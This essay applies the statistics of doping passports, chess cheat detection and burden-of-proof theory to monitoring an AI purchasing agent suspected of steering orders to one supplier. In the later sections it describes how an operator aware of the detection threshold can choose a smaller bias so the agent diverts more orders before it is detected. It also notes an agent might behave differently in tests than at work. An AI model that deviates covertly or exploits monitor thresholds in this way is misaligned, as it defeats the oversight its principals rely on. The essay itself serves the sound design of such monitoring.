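The agency says a value outside the 99% range has a chance of 1 in 100 or less of being "due to normal physiological variation". This is the prosecutor's fallacy, since 1 in 100 is the chance that a healthy, undoped athlete would produce such a value. The same mistake leads *Athlete biological passport* to reproduce a scale on which 99.8% means "practically proved doping".

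The 1% chance also applies to every new sample. If the model is right, a clean athlete who gives 17 samples has a 16% chance of at least one abnormal haemoglobin value, and the OFF-score raises the chance of a false flag further. Suppose 100 of 1,000 athletes dope and the model flags half of those 100 at some point. It would also flag about 141 of the 900 clean athletes, so roughly three quarters of the flagged athletes would be clean.

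### From a flag to a charge

A flag leads only to a review. An expert who doesn't know the athlete's name looks at the whole passport and labels it "normal", "suspicious", "likely doping" or "likely medical condition". To label a flagged passport "likely doping", the expert must think either that doping is highly likely and a natural or medical cause unlikely, or that doping is likely and such a cause highly unlikely. If the software hasn't flagged the passport, the expert must think that doping is highly likely and such a cause highly unlikely.

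The World Anti-Doping Agency says that the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is ultimately what matters. But it attaches no numbers to "likely" or "highly likely", and it tells experts not to assume any particular pattern of doping. That instruction is sensible because athletes dope in many ways, but it leaves the alternative vague. Without a stated alternative, nobody can check an expert's ratio the way a firm can check the ratio of 5 for a purchase from C.

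After a verdict of "likely doping", the case continues as follows:

1. Two more experts review the passport without seeing the first opinion. All three must independently conclude "likely doping".
2. The three read the full file, including laboratory documents, and sign a joint report if they still agree.
3. The athlete receives the file and can offer an explanation.
4. The experts reconsider. If they are still unanimous, the authority charges the athlete, who can ask for a hearing.

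Requiring unanimity protects an athlete from one careless expert, but not from a mistaken assumption that all three share. In the biathlete's case, the experts unanimously found doping highly likely in 2017. A genetic test then found that he had a variant in a gene involved in how the body senses oxygen, and in 2018 all three withdrew their conclusion. In 2020, after a geneticist reported no evidence that the variant had any effect, all three returned to their original conclusion about the same blood values.

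### What the Court of Arbitration for Sport requires

The authority must prove doping to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the tribunal. This standard is higher than a balance of probability and lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it rises with the seriousness of the accusation. The court hasn't expressed it as a percentage. It has repeatedly accepted the passport as a reliable means of proving doping, so disputes now tend to be about the individual athlete's record.

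The biathlete's strongest argument was that his haemoglobin was still high after he retired. Two samples from late 2017 measured 17.7 and 18.5, both within the limits that the simplified model would have given him by then. An expert for the federation replied that the biathlete had known tests were coming and could have prepared for them. The sole arbitrator reasoned that since the biathlete hadn't shown a genetic cause, doping was the only plausible explanation. This reasoning relies heavily on the athlete's failure to explain his own biology. A retired athlete has less reason to dope, so continued high values should count at least somewhat in his favour.

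Other evidence counted against Ustyugov. His haemoglobin rose by 2.2 g/dL in four days shortly before the 2010 Olympics, and by 2.0 g/dL in under three weeks before his test at the 2014 Games. The arbitrator was not persuaded by his explanation of the timing. The Swiss Federal Tribunal rejected his final appeals in May 2025, according to the Biathlon Integrity Unit's *IBU and BIU Welcome Final Swiss Federal Tribunal Ruling in Ustyugov Case* (2025). By then the case against him also included data from a Moscow laboratory.

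Many cases depend on whether the record is reliable. In the World Athletics Disciplinary Tribunal's *World Athletics v Hillary Kipchirchir Chepkwony* (2026), two of a Kenyan runner's 17 samples were abnormal, mainly because they contained so few reticulocytes. He argued that one had become too cold in transit and that a private test on the same day as the other contradicted it. The rules require a sample's stability score, which is three times its average temperature in degrees Celsius plus the hours until analysis, to stay below 85. The two samples scored 64 and 43. The private test hadn't measured reticulocytes, and the tribunal banned him for four years.

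Tribunals are wary of private tests because the athlete chooses which results to show. An auditor has much the same reason to be wary of a log kept by the agent's own software. But tribunals don't always reject private tests. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2024) heard two charges against the tennis player Simona Halep, one over a banned drug in her urine and one over her passport. It treated a private blood sample as reliable in her circumstances, dismissed the passport charge and cut her ban from four years to nine months.

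### How many dopers does it catch?

The passport is weak at detecting small, frequent doses. Ashenden, Gough and colleagues (2011) injected ten volunteers with EPO twice a week for up to 12 weeks. Their total haemoglobin rose by about 10%, as much as after a transfusion of two bags of blood, but the passport software flagged none of them during the treatment. Even after ten drug-free samples, the simplified model detects a rise of 0.5 g/dL in haemoglobin concentration only 4% of the time.

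False positives are harder to measure, partly because "specificity" can be calculated per value or per athlete. *Validation of whole-blood transcriptome signature during microdose recombinant human erythropoietin (rHuEpo) administration* tested the model on doped and placebo groups with a blinded analyst, and counted a placebo profile as correct only if none of its values was abnormal. A model that classifies 99% of single values correctly would then classify only 84% of clean athletes correctly if each gave 17 samples. The rules set no limit on how often three experts wrongly agree on doping, which is the error rate that matters most to an accused athlete.

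A flagged value is weaker evidence of doping when an athlete has given many samples, because a long record is more likely to include a flag by chance. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence*, a paper in defence of a banned medallist, reports that two of his 43 haemoglobin values fell outside his personal limits, one of them after a legal blood donation. If each clean sample has a 1% chance of falling outside the limits, about 35% of clean athletes with 43 samples would have at least one such value, and about 7% would have at least two. The two values alone are therefore weak evidence, although the experts also had his other markers and the pattern over time to consider.

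Ustyugov had four abnormal haemoglobin values in 17 samples. Under the simplified model, which assumes a standard deviation of 0.55 g/dL, this would happen to only about one clean athlete in 47,000. If his haemoglobin naturally varied with a standard deviation of 0.8 g/dL, the chance would be roughly 3%. That much variation would be unusual, since an expert testified that haemoglobin normally varies by less than 2% within one person. Still, assuming the larger variation raises the probability more than 1,000-fold, much as the figures for Lucia de Berk changed when statisticians allowed for differences between nurses.

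Altitude, training and illness can also change blood values. Thin air, for example, stimulates the body to make more of its own EPO. The model makes some allowance for altitude, and the experts can look at competition and training schedules. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*, a systematic review, concludes that the passport is "rather robust" to such factors. That conclusion is about athletes in general, so a tribunal still has to ask whether one of these factors explains a particular sample.

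Hailey (2011) made the broader legal objection in the *Duke Law Journal* that uncertainty about how the passport proves doping undermines the legitimacy of its findings. The review process answers part of this objection, since the athlete sees the file and can bring experts. But the process may also lead a tribunal to count the same intelligence twice. Under the 2027 rules, the authority may give the reviewing experts intelligence about the athlete, even at the blinded stage. A tribunal that also hears this intelligence separately could count it once on its own and again through the experts' opinion.

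### Chess requires five standard deviations

Chess has a similar problem, because a player can secretly consult a computer that plays better than any human. Strong players often find the best move on their own, so matching the computer's choice doesn't by itself prove cheating. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan has built a model for deciding when a player matches the computer too often.

*Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess* (Regan, 2017) describes a model that gives each legal move in a position a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. These probabilities form a policy for a typical player with a given rating, not one that the accused player has claimed. The test compares the accused player's moves with this policy and reports a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the player exceeded expectations.

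How often a player is expected to match the computer's moves depends on the position as well as the player. After Hans Niemann beat the world champion Magnus Carlsen in 2022 and faced suspicions of cheating, Regan examined the game. Niemann had matched the computer 71% of the time, about ten percentage points more than players of Carlsen's class usually do. But Regan told The Spectrum, a student newspaper, that the position offered many obvious moves and the model predicted 69%. An auditor who forgets a shortage at supplier A fails to make a similar adjustment for circumstances.

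Regan keeps suspicion separate from judgement. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) describes a quick screening of whole tournaments, which uses broad averages and serves only to direct attention. The full test takes hours per game. Players with suspicious screening scores often get normal scores on the full test, because they happened to face easy positions.

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), from the international chess federation, set three thresholds for the z-score:

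| Situation | Threshold | Chance for a fair player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-person chess, no other evidence | 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Online chess, no other evidence | 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 |
| In support of other evidence | 2.50 | 1 in 160 |

The thresholds are high partly because cheating is rare. Regan puts the rate at between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 in person, and around one in 50 online. FIDE interprets "comfortable satisfaction" as a 99% to 99.9% probability of cheating, and it needs more evidence where fewer people cheat. The thresholds also have to account for the large number of players. Regan counts nearly 100,000 player records a year in prize-giving events, so about one fair player a year would be accused at a threshold of 4.25, and only one every 35 years at 5.00.

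A high threshold also makes sense because crossing it has greater consequences than a passport flag. Under FIDE's rules, a player who crosses it is presumed to have cheated and must prove innocence if disciplinary proceedings follow.

FIDE estimates the odds of cheating at its online threshold of 4.25 at about 1,000 to 1. This roughly fits the base rate if half of all cheats reach the threshold. But those odds are an average over everyone above the threshold, and the evidence is weaker against a player who only just reaches it. If cheating shifts the bell curve without changing its width, the likelihood ratio at exactly 5.00, the in-person threshold, can be at most e^12.5, or about 268,000. With one cheat in 10,000 players, the odds are then at most 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. At exactly 4.25 online, the odds could be as high as 171 to 1. The in-person threshold may therefore fall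 short of FIDE's own target for a borderline player, even though it looks far stricter than the online one.

### What carries over to AI agents

An agent's own baseline is useful when the operator's claim covers a range. Suppose an operator promises that C will get at most 1.5% of tied orders, and one agent has given C 0.8% for a year. If C's share rises to 1.4%, the agent is still within the claim, but the change is a good reason to look at its settings.

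The firm could also separate flagging a case from judging it, as anti-doping does. Software would flag unusual logs, and an engineer who doesn't know which operator is involved would examine the configuration and the inputs. The operator would then see the evidence and respond to it before the firm made an accusation. If the firm wants several reviewers, they should check different things, such as the code, the inputs and the claimed probabilities, because three people reading the same log will probably make the same mistake.

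Baselines are less stable for agents than for athletes, because a supplier can replace an agent's model overnight. A shift in the agent's behavior after an update may be harmless, so the firm has to start a new baseline, as anti-doping authorities do when they reset a passport after a doping finding or an acquittal. Frequent updates could leave the firm with almost no baseline. With 100 tied rounds between updates, an honest agent's record would contain only about one purchase from C.

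The firm can ask the operator to run each new version of the agent through thousands of tied rounds before deployment, whereas anti-doping authorities can't test a copy of an athlete in a laboratory. These runs are useful only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. The federation's expert raised the same doubt about the samples the biathlete gave after retirement.

The most serious problem is an agent that deviates from the beginning. Suppose it gives C 5% of tied orders, and the firm learns its baseline from 1,000 of those rounds, plus population data worth another 200 rounds at the claimed probabilities. C's baseline share will then be about 4.3%. Even if the firm stops updating the baseline at that point, detecting the favouritism at a false-accusation rate of 0.001 will take about 13,400 more rounds on average, compared with 167 if the firm tested against the claimed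 policy. If the firm keeps updating the baseline, it may never detect the favouritism.

Athletes don't publish a claimed haemoglobin level, so anti-doping authorities have to estimate what is normal partly from the test results of the athletes they suspect. An AI agent's operator can state a policy before the agent places its first order, so the firm should test for deviation against that policy and use the agent's own history only to notice when its behaviour has changed.

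## Where should the threshold lie, given the costs of both errors?

The firm has so far mostly used a false-accusation rate of 0.001 without asking why it should be that number. One way to choose a threshold is to start from the consequences of each error.

Let F be the cost of accusing an honest agent, M the cost of leaving a deviating agent alone, and p the probability that this agent is deviating, given everything the firm knows. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not accusing has an expected cost of p × M. Accusing is therefore cheaper when

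p > F / (F + M)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this use of decision theory in trials to papers by John Kaplan in 1968 and Alan Cullison in 1969. The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M, so the firm doesn't have to express either cost in money.

Suppose a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed deviation. The firm should then accuse the purchasing agent when the probability of deviation passes 10/11 (about 91%), or odds of 10 to 1. If one agent in 1,000 deviates, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so by Bayes' rule the likelihood ratio has to reach 9,990, or 9.2 nats. An agent that sends 5% of its tied orders to C produces an average of 0.0414 nats of evidence per tied round, so the average wait is about 223 tied rounds (ignoring overshoot, as in all the waits below).

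The table changes one input at a time.

| What changes | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed | Average rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 91% | 9,990 | 223 |
| Both errors equally costly | 50% | 999 | 167 |
| False accusation 100 times as costly | 99% | 99,900 | 278 |
| One agent in 10 deviates | 91% | 90 | 109 |
| One agent in 10,000 deviates | 91% | 99,990 | 278 |
| C gets 3% instead of 5% | 91% | 9,990 | 699 |
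| C gets 2% instead of 5% | 91% | 9,990 | 2,350 |

As with the earlier thresholds, a tenfold change in the cost ratio or the base rate changes the wait by only about 56 rounds, and the size of the deviation affects it far more.

### The cost of waiting

Kaplan's rule suits a trial, which has to end in a verdict. A firm can wait and look at the agent's log again tomorrow, and if it ignores that option, it will accuse agents much too early.

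Suppose a false accusation does as much harm as ten diverted orders, and the agent has 10,000 tied rounds ahead of it. A deviating agent would divert 400 orders over those rounds, so the formula gives a threshold of 10/410, or 2.4%. The likelihood ratio then has to reach only 25, and up to one honest agent in 25 would eventually reach that ratio.

The mistake is to compare accusing now with never accusing. What the firm loses by holding off is the harm done while it gathers more evidence. Let c be the harm a deviating agent does per round, K the KL divergence per round, π the base rate and b the likelihood ratio at which the firm accuses. An honest agent reaches b with probability of about 1/b, and a deviating one takes about (ln b)/K rounds, so the expected cost per agent is

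(1 − π) × F/b + π × c × (ln b)/K

Raising b makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the total is lowest if the firm accuses when the odds of deviation reach

F / (c/K)

Here c/K is the harm done in the time it takes to gather one more nat of evidence. For the suspected policy, that takes about 24 rounds, in which C gets about one extra order. The odds should therefore roughly equal the harm of a false accusation, measured in diverted orders. If that harm is ten orders, the odds are again about 10 to 1 and the wait is 223 rounds. For every 1,000 agents, the two kinds of error together then do about as much harm as ten diverted orders, compared with about 400 at the threshold of 25.

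The same formula sets a lower threshold when evidence comes slowly. If C gets only 2% of tied orders, gathering one nat of evidence takes about 255 rounds, during which 2.6 orders are diverted, so odds of about 4 to 1, or 80%, are enough to accuse.

### Whose costs count?

Missed deviations harm the firm, but most of the harm from a false accusation falls on the operator. Suppose a false accusation costs the firm as much as one diverted order, because it has to replace the agent, and costs the operator as much as 50 diverted orders in lost contracts. A firm that counted only its own costs would accuse once the probability of deviation reached about 51%. If it also counted the operator's costs, it would wait until the probability reached 98%.

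Making the firm compensate operators it has wrongly accused would bring the two figures closer, but only when the mistake is discovered. Asking each side to state its costs would not work well, since both have a reason to exaggerate. Supplier A, which loses the diverted orders, may not be consulted at all.

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, suspects that how much an error troubles people depends heavily on whether the person it harms is in the room. In a criminal trial, everybody can see the defendant, while the future victims of a crime that a conviction would have deterred are only a statistic. In a civil trial, the injured party is there too, and people seem much less troubled by mistaken findings of liability. In a dispute between a firm and an operator, which error troubles people more could depend on who attends the meeting.

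### Ten guilty agents for one honest one

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Benjamin Franklin preferred a ratio of 100 to one, and *In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) mentions even higher ratios.

Reading Blackstone's ten as a ratio of costs gives the 91% threshold above. The ratio of errors depends on both the threshold and how the evidence is distributed among the agents, so a firm using this threshold won't necessarily miss ten deviating agents for every honest one it accuses.

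If 1,000 of a million agents deviate and the threshold is 9,990, a firm that checks each log once, after 100 tied rounds, will miss about 927 deviating agents and accuse about two honest ones. If it keeps checking indefinitely, it will catch all 1,000 deviating agents but may accuse up to 100 honest ones. The cost ratio is 10 in both cases, yet checking once misses about 500 deviating agents per false accusation, while checking indefinitely misses none.

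Aiming for a particular ratio of errors would be worse. Kaplow imagines a town where the police ticket parked cars at random and the court upholds each ticket on a coin toss. Nobody pays the meter because paying makes no difference, so the court never wrongly finds a driver liable. A good system can look terrible by the same measure, because if it deters almost everybody, the few people it punishes may be mostly innocent.

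### Tribe's objections

In 1971 the American legal scholar Laurence Tribe attacked the use of such formulas in trials. One of his worries was that people would neglect costs that are hard to measure in favor of those that are easy to measure. The firm can count every diverted order, but it can only guess how an accusation affects an operator's reputation.

Tribe also doubted that all false convictions are equally bad. Convicting an innocent person who seemed certainly guilty is a misfortune, but convicting one whose guilt seemed barely more likely than not is worse, because the court knew the risk. If the harm depends on how probable guilt seemed, there may be no single threshold. He thought a court that openly accepts a one-in-20 chance of convicting an innocent person fails to respect the accused, even if courts that never mention a number make just as many mistakes.

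According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thresholds can vary with the stakes of a case and can help us understand standards of proof even if no juror ever calculates one. But software that evaluates an agent's log by multiplying likelihood ratios needs a numerical threshold, and leaving that number unstated doesn't reduce the risk of accusing an honest agent.

With the costs in the example, misjudging the threshold also does limited damage. A threshold ten times too high raises the expected cost of errors by about 14%, and one ten times too low raises it by about 65%. A firm that is unsure of its costs or its base rate should therefore round the threshold up.

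Tribe wanted lawmakers to set the standard of proof for all cases at once, because a juror who hopes that the accused is guilty may lower it without noticing. This advice is worth following in any case, so the engineer who first suspected the purchasing agent should not decide how much evidence is enough.

### Deterrence and discouragement

Kaplow's deeper objection is that the probability of guilt is usually the wrong thing to look at. If the purpose of a sanction is to change behaviour, he argues, we should ask what happens when the threshold drops slightly. Some people who were about to do harm will be deterred. Others will give up something harmless because it could get them into trouble, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The best threshold is where these gains and losses balance.

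Suppose the firm's monitoring is so good that no operator ever cheats. Everyone it accuses is then honest, so p is zero and under Kaplan's rule the firm should never accuse anybody. But if it never did, operators would have no reason to stay honest.

An operator who fears being accused could stop the purchasing agent from ever buying from C, even though the claimed policy gives C one in 100 tied orders. The firm would then lose the backup supplier that the occasional orders were meant to keep.

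Kaplow points out that a higher threshold can even lead to more false accusations. If it tempts more operators to cheat, the firm will have more missing money to investigate, and more honest agents will come under scrutiny.

Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct differently. When an authority decides whether to grant a licence, the applicant's likelihood of doing harm matters directly, and the best rule comes much closer to weighing probabilities and costs as Kaplan did. Suspending an agent is mostly this kind of decision, since its main effect is to stop that agent's next orders. Publicly exposing an operator works more through its effect on other operators, so Kaplow's questions matter more there. Both approaches can produce a critical value for the likelihood ratio, which Kaplow (2024) uses to compare legal rules.

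### What an operator does with a known threshold

Suppose C pays the operator a bribe for each diverted order. At a threshold of 9,990, an agent that gives C 5% of its tied orders diverts about nine before the firm accuses it. Cheating at that rate loses the operator money if an accusation costs it more than nine bribes. If the firm makes the threshold 100 times stricter, the agent diverts about 13 orders before the accusation, so a somewhat larger penalty can offset a much stricter threshold.

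But an operator who knows the threshold can also choose a smaller bias, which diverts more orders before it is detected, about 24 if C gets 2% and 188 if it gets 1.1%. A penalty equal to ten bribes would deter the larger bias but not these smaller ones. The firm had treated the base rate and the size of the deviation as fixed when calculating the threshold, but both depend partly on where the threshold is set.

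Economists study this sort of problem as a repeated game. In the model of Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, an employer can't see how hard a worker tries, only whether each task succeeds. With proper effort, a task succeeds with probability a. The employer pays a fixed wage for R tasks and then counts the successes. The worker passes this review with at least

a × R − B

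successes, where B is a margin for bad luck. After a failed review, the two deal with each other for a while on the worse terms they would have agreed for a single task, and then a new review begins.

The margin B should grow faster than √R but more slowly than R, the number of tasks in the review. Luck changes the number of successes by an amount that grows only as √R, so a hard-working employee almost never fails a long enough review. Meanwhile B/R shrinks, so the slacking the margin allows per task also becomes negligible. Radner proves that if both sides care enough about the future, neither gains by departing from such an arrangement, and both do nearly as well as they would if effort were visible.

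For the purchasing agent, the review would count orders to C and allow up to R/100 + B of them. The table uses B = 0.04 × R^(3/4).

| Tied rounds per review | Margin B | Honest agents that fail | Margin as a share of rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.3 orders | 8% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 40 orders | 1 in 17,000 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,265 orders | Practically none | 0.13% |

Long reviews are less likely to accuse honest agents falsely, but they are slow to stop agents that deviate. An agent that gives C 5% of orders diverts about 400 orders before a 10,000-round review ends, compared with nine under the running test, so a firm would want a running test as well.

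Reviews also invite a kind of cheating that Radner describes. A worker who has already met the quota has no reason to try for the rest of the period, and neither does one who is too far behind to meet it. If C has had 99 orders with 100 rounds to go, the purchasing agent can send it another 41 and still pass. If C has had 141 by chance, the agent has already failed and has no reason not to send it every remaining order. Radner suggests rewarding successes beyond the quota and making the penalty depend on the size of the shortfall. The firm could similarly charge the operator for each order above the limit, so that the penalty keeps growing after the agent has failed.

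Hiding the running count from the operator would make this harder, but *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) shows that patient parties gain little from withholding feedback. Pooling evidence over a long period makes the verdict more accurate but also requires harsher punishments, and the two effects nearly cancel. When the players have a finite number of actions, secrecy can reduce the inefficiency by at most a factor that grows as √(−ln(1 − δ)), where δ measures how much they value the next period relative to this one. Leaving aside a constant, that factor rises only from 2.1 to 3.0 as δ goes from 0.99 to 0.9999. Sugaya and Wolitzky's earlier work found large gains from secrecy in some games with less patient players, so a firm dealing with short-lived operators may still have good reason to hide the count.

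### More evidence for harsher steps

A firm can usually respond to a suspected deviation in steps. It can first inspect the agent's settings, then suspend the agent, and only at the end expose the operator publicly, which could ruin it. The harm from acting wrongly and the harm from wrongly failing to act differ at each step, so each step needs its own threshold.

Suppose a needless inspection, which wastes an engineer's afternoon, is a fiftieth as bad as failing to inspect a deviating agent. The ratio for suspension stays at 10. Exposure is the hardest step to reverse, since customers may remember the accusation and miss the retraction, so suppose that wrongly exposing an honest operator is 1,000 times as bad as failing to expose a dishonest one. With a base rate of one in 1,000, the thresholds are as follows.

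| Step | Cost ratio | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed | Average rounds | Honest agents ever affected, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | 1/50 | 2% | 20 | 72 | 1 in 20 |
| Suspension | 10 | 91% | 9,990 | 223 | 1 in 9,990 |
| Public exposure | 1,000 | 99.9% | 999,000 | 334 | 1 in 999,000 |

A firm with 10,000 agents, ten of them deviating, might inspect up to 500 honest ones over the years and suspend about one. If its engineers can't manage that many inspections, then inspections cost more than the firm assumed, and it should raise the threshold for inspection.

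An early inspection also changes how long the later steps take. Suppose engineers find an unexplained change in the settings of 80% of deviating agents and 1% of honest ones. Finding such a change has a likelihood ratio of 80. At the inspection threshold, it raises the probability of deviation from 2% to about 62%, which is not enough for suspension. But the log now has to supply a ratio of only 125 instead of 9,990, which takes about 117 rounds in total instead of 223. If the engineers find nothing, the wait goes up to about 261 rounds. (These figures assume that the settings and the purchases are independent evidence once we know whether the agent is honest.)

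Suspension stops the log from growing, so the last factor of 100 needed for exposure must come from evidence outside the log. Proof that C's owner paid the operator would be enough, since such payments had a likelihood ratio of 200 in the earlier example.

*How to Be Reasonable* (2016), a post on the blog The Big Questions, uses a simple model of crime to argue that harsher punishments need less evidence, not more. In this model, a year in prison deters too few people to justify the risk of convicting an innocent person on weak evidence. A 50-year sentence deters many more, so jurors should convict even when the evidence is fairly weak. The post's standard is whatever an average citizen would choose, knowing that he might become a victim of either crime or the courts.

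The severity of a step does not by itself determine how much evidence it needs. As Kaplow notes, high stakes make both errors worse, and multiplying both harms by the same number does not change the threshold. A harsher step needs more evidence only if its harm to honest agents grows faster than the good it does. That seems likely for exposure if the firm has already suspended the agent, because suspension has stopped the diverted orders and the only benefit exposure can add is deterring other operators. If that deterrent effect turned out to be large, the firm should lower the ratio of 1,000.

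### When to pay for a human reviewer

Software can do some of the reading in the inspection step. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide the work between people and AI when testing which of two rates is correct, such as whether an agent improperly steered 1% or 5% of a firm's orders. An AI judge can assess each order cheaply but makes mistakes, while a human reviewer is expensive but, in the paper's model, always right.

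The SCALE procedure extends Wald's two-boundary test. For each order, it can consult only the AI, only a person, or the AI first and then a person if the AI's report leaves enough doubt. A human answer adds little evidence after a clear report, so most of the reviewers' time goes to unclear cases. The test has to account for that selection. If engineers rechecked only the orders to C and removed those that proved proper, any mistakes among the orders to A would stay in the log and bias the result.

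In simulations, SCALE cost up to 39% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. The savings were largest when human review was moderately expensive.

Ham and colleagues count the firm's spending on data, AI and reviewers, but not its losses while it waits for them. If an engineer needs two days and the agent handles 50 tied rounds a day, a deviating agent will divert about four more orders in that time. The firm could avoid most of that loss by requiring a person to approve every order to C in the meantime, which would delay only about one tied order in 100 if the agent is honest.
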